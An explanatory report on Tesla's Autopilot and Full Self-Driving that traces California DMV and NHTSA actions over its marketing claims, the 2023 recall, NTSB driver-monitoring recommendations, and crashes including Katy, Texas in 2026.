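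On 17 February 2026 the California DMV announced that Tesla had stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing and would keep its licences. *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026), the department's announcement, also stated that companies that make false claims about their vehicles "endanger lives", but it cited no crash data. Carscoops (2026) reported that Tesla had also discontinued the Autopilot feature itself in the United States and Canada.

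Tesla had complied but did not accept the finding. In a lawsuit dated 13 February, four days before the announcement, it asked the Los Angeles County Superior Court to vacate the order, which Tesla said "wrongfully and baselessly" labelled it a false advertiser (Konnath, 2026, *Tesla Says Calif. DMV 'Baselessly' Called It A False Advertiser*).

The name "Full Self-Driving", which Homendy had called misleading, thus remained in use in California with "(Supervised)" added. The addition indicates that buyers must watch the road, which the old label did not, but it is an odd match for "full". Neither of the DMV's announcements mentions Homendy or the NTSB, and the department was applying state advertising law, which the NTSB does not enforce.

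California buyers have also sued Tesla, alleging that it misrepresented its cars' hardware as sufficient for full self-driving and so persuaded them to pay extra for software that does not work. On 16 October 2026 a federal appeals court threw out orders that had let them sue as a group. The judges held that the plaintiffs could not show that every buyer had seen the statement about hardware on Tesla's website, according to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims* (2026). The court did not decide whether the statement was false, and the case continues. The ruling shows that general claims about marketing are vulnerable because buyers see different parts of it, though they are least likely to miss a product's name.

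### NHTSA's questions about public statements

In 2024, NHTSA emailed Tesla to object that the company's public statements implied its cars could drive themselves, and asked it to revisit them. ABC News' *US agency says Tesla's public statements imply that its vehicles can drive* reports that the email became public with a letter about crashes in sun glare, fog and airborne dust, including one that killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Pete Buttigieg, then Transportation Secretary, was among those who had accused Tesla of using deceptive names.

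Two years later, the agency was more specific. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter of 2 July, listed 15 examples of public claims about the software: one from Tesla's website, ten from the company's account on X (formerly Twitter), and four from Musk's. For each, the agency asked Tesla whether the claim matched what the system was designed to do and what it had done in testing or on the road. It also asked whether the claim implied more automation than the system has, and whether Tesla had revised it or planned to.

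When a driver wondered whether he was now allowed to text at the wheel, Musk posted in reply, "Depending on context of surrounding traffic, yes." He also shared a video of a driver who makes espresso, leans the seat back until the steering wheel is out of reach and talks of taking a nap. In reply to a post saying that the software struggled in fog, rain and direct sunlight, he wrote that it "can operate in all conditions". Tesla's website pairs the slogan "Drives for You" with a footnote, in smaller print, stating that the driver must actively supervise.

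These examples weaken Tesla's claim to have explained the need for supervision "clearly and consistently", and by 2026 the posts were arguably a bigger problem than the name. A driver who reads "(Supervised)" on the order page and then sees the chief executive approve of texting while driving gets contradictory instructions, and the more permissive one comes from the better-known source.

NHTSA put its points as questions and did not conclude that any statement was false. It wrote that drivers in the nine crashes under investigation may not have known that conditions had impaired the system, or may not have known that they were responsible for intervening. Not knowing they were responsible is the kind of misunderstanding Homendy had described. But a driver who was not misled by the name could still be unaware that the system was impaired if the car failed to warn him. The agency also asked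 for any research Tesla had used to check whether consumers' expectations match what the system can do in poor visibility. It gave the company until 12 August to reply.

### A different name in Europe

In October 2026 Tesla renamed Full Self-Driving "Tesla Assisted Driving" in Europe after Germany objected that the old name was misleading (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla drops 'Full Self-Driving' name in Europe after Germany pushback*). The regulators' reasoning was similar to Homendy's, because the system needs constant supervision and the driver remains fully responsible (The News International, 2026, *Tesla renames 'full self-driving' to 'assisted driving' in Europe*). Tesla changed the name to help win regulatory approval for the system in Europe, according to *Tesla Drops 'Self-Driving' Branding to Appease Europe Regulators* (Claims Journal, 2026), so the change is not evidence that the company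 agreed with its critics.

In the United States the product is still called Full Self-Driving (Supervised), while Tesla uses a different name in Europe. Whether the name affects safety remains untested, and a simple comparison of crash rates would not settle it because European roads, rules and drivers differ too much from American ones.

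## What became of the two requests, 2021 to 2026

More than four years after Homendy's letter, the NTSB was still dissatisfied with one of the six carmakers that had received H-17-42, its request for better driver monitoring. A footnote in the NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode and Stationary* (2026), a March report on two crashes involving Fords, lists five companies as "Open—Acceptable Response" and one as "Open—Unacceptable Response." The board did not name the sixth company, but it is almost certainly Tesla, the only one with the lower rating in February 2021.

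The last confirmed rating for H-17-41, on limiting where the systems work, is Tesla's "unacceptable" of February 2021. The March 2026 report describes the request without giving a status. The request itself seems to be open. The NTSB's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations*, a web page still online in August 2026, lists it on the same line as a note that "this recommendation was closed on 9/15/2024". But the note refers to a single recommendation and directly follows H-17-43, so it probably applies to that separate request, which asks two trade associations to tell their members about such safeguards.

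Neither rating shows whether Tesla ever formally responded, because the board can give an "unacceptable" rating for either an unpersuasive reply or no reply. The board's 2026 discussion of H-17-42 mentions no reply from Tesla.

The original request may have gone to the wrong person at Tesla. The NTSB's *New Safety Recommendations*, a set of the 2017 letters, shows that the board wrote to officials for safety, regulatory or government affairs at Volkswagen, Nissan and Volvo, but to the vice president of business development at Tesla. That might explain why Tesla missed a deadline in December 2017, but it could not explain why the company stayed silent after the board's chair wrote to its chief executive.

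### The 2023 recall

Tesla changed its cars in these years, and its recall of Autopilot followed an investigation by NHTSA. In recommendation H-20-2, issued in 2020 after the Mountain View crash, the NTSB had asked NHTSA to investigate whether foreseeable misuse of Autopilot, including use outside the conditions it was designed for, posed an unreasonable risk, and to make Tesla correct any defect. The board thought NHTSA's first Autopilot investigation, which ended in 2017, had not thoroughly examined misuse or whether the driver monitoring worked. In February 2021 the NTSB saw no sign that NHTSA was ready to respond effectively to the recommendation, but by March 2026 it rated NHTSA's response as acceptable.

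NHTSA opened its new investigation in August 2021, two months before Homendy wrote to Musk, so her letter cannot have prompted it. Within a year the agency had upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, a more detailed stage that can lead to a recall. NHTSA (2022) asked Tesla for the evidence behind how long drivers could keep their hands off the wheel before a warning. It also asked how the cabin camera affected the alerts, and what changed if an owner declined to share camera data with Tesla. For each crash on its list, it asked for the type of road and whether the driver had used a device to defeat the monitoring. If Tesla did not respond fully, it could be fined up to $24,423 per violation per day, to a maximum of about $122 million.

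On 16 October 2023 NHTSA began meeting with Tesla about the agency's concerns, according to NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024). On 12 December Tesla filed a recall of more than two million cars, covering every model equipped with any version of Autopilot. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) records Tesla's conclusion that in certain circumstances the system's controls "may be insufficient". This was a considerable concession, because Tesla had earlier told the NTSB that the driver determines where the system may operate.

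The remedy, a software update, made the visual warnings more prominent and added checks when a driver switched Autosteer on or used it away from limited-access highways. It also suspended the feature for drivers who repeatedly failed to show that they were paying attention.

Four months later NHTSA opened a review of whether the update had worked. It estimated that 2,031,220 cars were affected and listed 20 crashes. It wanted to know whether the new controls dealt adequately with misuse, confusion about which mode the car was in, and use in places Tesla had not designed the system for. Owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and could readily reverse it. *U.S. investigators ask Tesla why there have been 20 crashes since carmaker* (Krisher, 2024) reported that in May 2024 the agency asked Tesla how and why it had developed the fix.

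Twenty crashes among two million cars do not show that the update failed. To judge that, NHTSA would need to know the crash rate per mile on Autopilot before and after the update, and how many of the 20 drivers had stopped paying attention. The agency's 2024 documents do not settle whether the update failed.

Crash counts are also a poor way to compare Tesla with other carmakers. Since 2021 NHTSA has required companies to report serious crashes if a Level 2 system was in use during the 30 seconds before the crash. By December 2025 Tesla had reported 2,439 incidents, about 85 percent of the total. But most of Tesla's reports came from data its cars send to the company, while Ford learned of one fatal crash from an online forum and of another when NTSB investigators contacted it. The NTSB concluded that the database probably misses many crashes. So some of the gap between Tesla and its competitors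 must come from how well each company detects crashes.

### Limits on where drivers can use the software

The recall brought Tesla closer to meeting H-17-41 but did not fulfill it. Extra checks outside limited-access highways may discourage drivers from using Autosteer there, but a driver who passes the checks can keep using it.

Tesla has since discontinued Autopilot in the United States and Canada. That addresses new cars but does not by itself restrict those already sold.

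Full Self-Driving (Supervised) is harder to measure against the request. Tesla intends it for city and residential streets as well as highways, so a limit by road type would exclude little. Any meaningful limit would have to cover conditions such as fog, glare and darkness. Musk has claimed that the software can operate in all conditions. If that were true, Tesla would have nothing to restrict and would satisfy H-17-41 without adding any safeguard. Otherwise, the car needs to recognise the conditions it cannot handle and not drive in them, or at least hand back control in good time. NHTSA is investigating whether the car can recognise those conditions.

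Ford's BlueCruise, another Level 2 system, shows that a stricter approach is practical. Its hands-free mode works only on roads that Ford has mapped and approved, and the board praised this because it does not rely on drivers to obey a manual. Ford does not apply the same restriction to the mode that requires hands on the wheel, which drivers can use on most roads with suitable lane markings at speeds of up to 113 mph.

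The two fatal Ford crashes that the board investigated, in San Antonio and Philadelphia in 2024, both happened on interstate highways where Ford permitted hands-free driving. As with the Mountain View crash, a limit by road type could not have prevented them. The Philadelphia crash does support a finer limit, because the car was going about 72 mph in a work zone where the speed limit had dropped to 45, and BlueCruise did not adjust for the work zone.

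### From the steering wheel to the cabin camera

Tesla has come closer to meeting H-17-42. It had begun changing its driver monitoring before Homendy wrote, and by October 2021 it had introduced stricter checks and started using cameras inside the car, according to Teslarati, a news site that covers the company. In 2024 Tesla made the camera the main check in Full Self-Driving (Supervised), so drivers watching the road no longer had to keep applying force to the wheel.

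H-17-42 covers both sensing and alerts, and a camera helps with the sensing. In 2026 the board wrote that a camera, unlike steering-wheel torque, gives direct information about where the driver is looking.

The board had never considered hands on the wheel a good measure of attention, so by its reasoning, relaxing the wheel check was not necessarily a step backwards. Musk's suggestion that drivers may text, depending on the traffic, is much harder to reconcile with the board's request. A car that can detect its driver looking at a phone and gives no warning has better sensing than the 2016 Model S, but it does not provide the alert the board asked for.

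The Ford crashes show how much driver monitoring depends on the software that interprets the camera's images. In San Antonio, the driver spent most of the last five seconds before the crash looking at the car's central screen. He glanced at the road three times, for at most 0.4 seconds each and one second in total. Each glance restarted the countdown to a warning, so the system treated him as attentive while he drove at about 75 mph towards a stationary car.

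The driver in Philadelphia was probably using her phone. Investigators had another person sit in the same position in the same model of car and look at a phone held at the top of the steering wheel. The system consistently recorded him as looking through the windscreen, because its camera could not see the phone.

Euro NCAP, the European crash-testing programme, already checks for both faults. To earn top marks, a car must warn a driver who looks away for more than three seconds, and must also add up shorter glances. Looking away for a total of ten seconds within any 30-second period counts as distraction, and the count resets only after the driver watches the road for two full seconds. The car must also detect a phone held near the top of the wheel.

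These faults were in Ford's system, and Tesla's may not share them, but they mean that fitting a camera does not prove a company has met H-17-42. Better cameras also would not stop drivers from adapting to the system. In *Opening Remarks on the Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial*, Homendy cited a 2024 study in which drivers learned the sequence of a system's warnings and worked out when they could do other things. Joshua Brown's touches on the wheel in 2016, each in time to stop the louder chime, fit that pattern.

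The board still rated Tesla "unacceptable" years after the company had started using cabin cameras. The board may have found the cameras inadequate, or Tesla may just never have explained them in a formal response. The other five companies had earned better ratings by describing what they were doing, so Tesla might have improved its own by describing the cameras in a letter.

### NHTSA's investigations of Full Self-Driving

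In October 2024 NHTSA opened an investigation into how FSD performs in poor visibility, after several crashes, one of them fatal. In March 2026 it upgraded the case to an engineering analysis of about 3.2 million vehicles. The agency is examining whether the software detects when glare, fog or dust has impaired its cameras and whether it warns the driver soon enough to react. The case was still open in July 2026, when NHTSA sent Tesla its questions about the company's public statements.

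This is the same issue as H-17-41 in a new form. Unlike the type of road, visibility changes from one minute to the next, and the car has to judge it with the same cameras that fog or glare affects. NHTSA's old objection that no single test could cover every condition is stronger here than it was for roads with cross traffic.

In October 2025, NHTSA opened a separate investigation into traffic violations, beginning with 58 incidents. In some, cars ran red lights or moved into opposing lanes. The Next Web, a technology news site, described such incidents as part of the engineering analysis that NHTSA escalated in March 2026, but it appears to have confused the two investigations.

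Neither of the 2017 requests would stop a car from running a red light on a street where Tesla intended it to drive. Driver monitoring still affects the outcome, because an attentive driver may have only a second or two to brake and an inattentive one will probably not brake at all. In 2021 Homendy objected to Tesla bringing the software to city streets before it had dealt with driver attention, and incidents like these made her objection reasonable. They do not show how often FSD makes such mistakes, or whether it makes them more often than people do.

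### Homendy's appeal to the regulator

At the board's 31 March 2026 meeting on the Ford crashes, Homendy reviewed the Tesla crashes in Williston, Culver City (the fire-truck collision near Los Angeles), Mountain View and Delray Beach. She said overreliance on automation had played a role in all of them, but did not name Tesla. She directed most of her criticism at the federal government, which she said leaves carmakers "to create and test to their own standards".

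Homendy also cautioned manufacturers about presenting automation as the solution to road deaths. She told the meeting that she uses adaptive cruise control in her own Subaru but avoids its lane-centring, because "I will get distracted". She supported her doubts with a 2024 finding by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety that cars with Level 2 systems did not crash less than similar cars with only warnings and emergency braking. The institute had studied older Nissans and BMWs, so its result may not hold for Tesla's newer software.

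The NTSB (2026) made similar new recommendations in letters dated 14 April. It asked NHTSA to require driver monitoring in every new car capable of Level 2 driving. The monitoring systems would have to add up short glances away from the road and distinguish a driver watching traffic from one looking at a phone in front of the windscreen. The board also asked the Department of Transportation for guidelines on designing Level 2 systems, including maximum speeds.

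A federal rule would bind Tesla even if the company never answered H-17-42. But NHTSA, like Tesla, can decline a recommendation, and it had declined H-17-38 twice. Action on monitoring seems somewhat more likely, because the agency told the board in July 2025 that it had the expertise to write a performance standard on its own, and it presented early results of its research that November.

### The Katy crash

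On the evening of 19 June 2026, a Tesla Model 3 ran off the end of a residential street in Katy, Texas, and crashed into a house, killing a 76-year-old woman inside. The driver told authorities he had been using driver assistance. According to Transport Topics, Homendy told Bloomberg on 24 June that the NTSB was considering an investigation. The board then opened one, and Tesla is a party to it. Tesla was also a party to the Mountain View investigation until the board removed the company.

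According to the NTSB's *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), a preliminary account of 15 July, the driver had engaged FSD (Supervised) but then overrode it by pressing the accelerator all the way down. The car was travelling at more than 70 mph in a 30 mph zone when it crashed, having gone straight on at a junction where the street ends and traffic must turn right. The car's data did not support the first impression that this was another case of a driver relying on a system that failed him.

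An Associated Press report in Fortune (2026) said the finding suggested the software was not to blame. The Next Web's *The driver who crashed a Tesla into a Texas home* went further, reporting that the NTSB said the driver, not FSD, had caused the crash. The board had called its findings preliminary and had not determined a probable cause. The Next Web also reported that the driver's phone contained searches for "Tesla FSD not aggressive enough" and that he told police he had passed out.

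The board has not explained why the driver pressed the pedal. In a Tesla, pressing the accelerator can override the speed the system has chosen without switching the system off, so it also matters whether FSD was still steering as the car approached the junction.

Limiting FSD to suitable roads would not have helped, since Tesla designed it for streets like this one. Driver monitoring might matter if the man did lose consciousness, because a camera could detect closed eyes or a slumped head. But an alert is little use to an unconscious driver, so the car would have had to override the accelerator and stop itself. If he was awake and pressed the accelerator on purpose, his attention was not the problem. In both cases, investigators have to consider whether a car with driver assistance engaged should deliver full power on a residential street when the accelerator is fully pressed, a question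 the board did not raise in either 2017 request.
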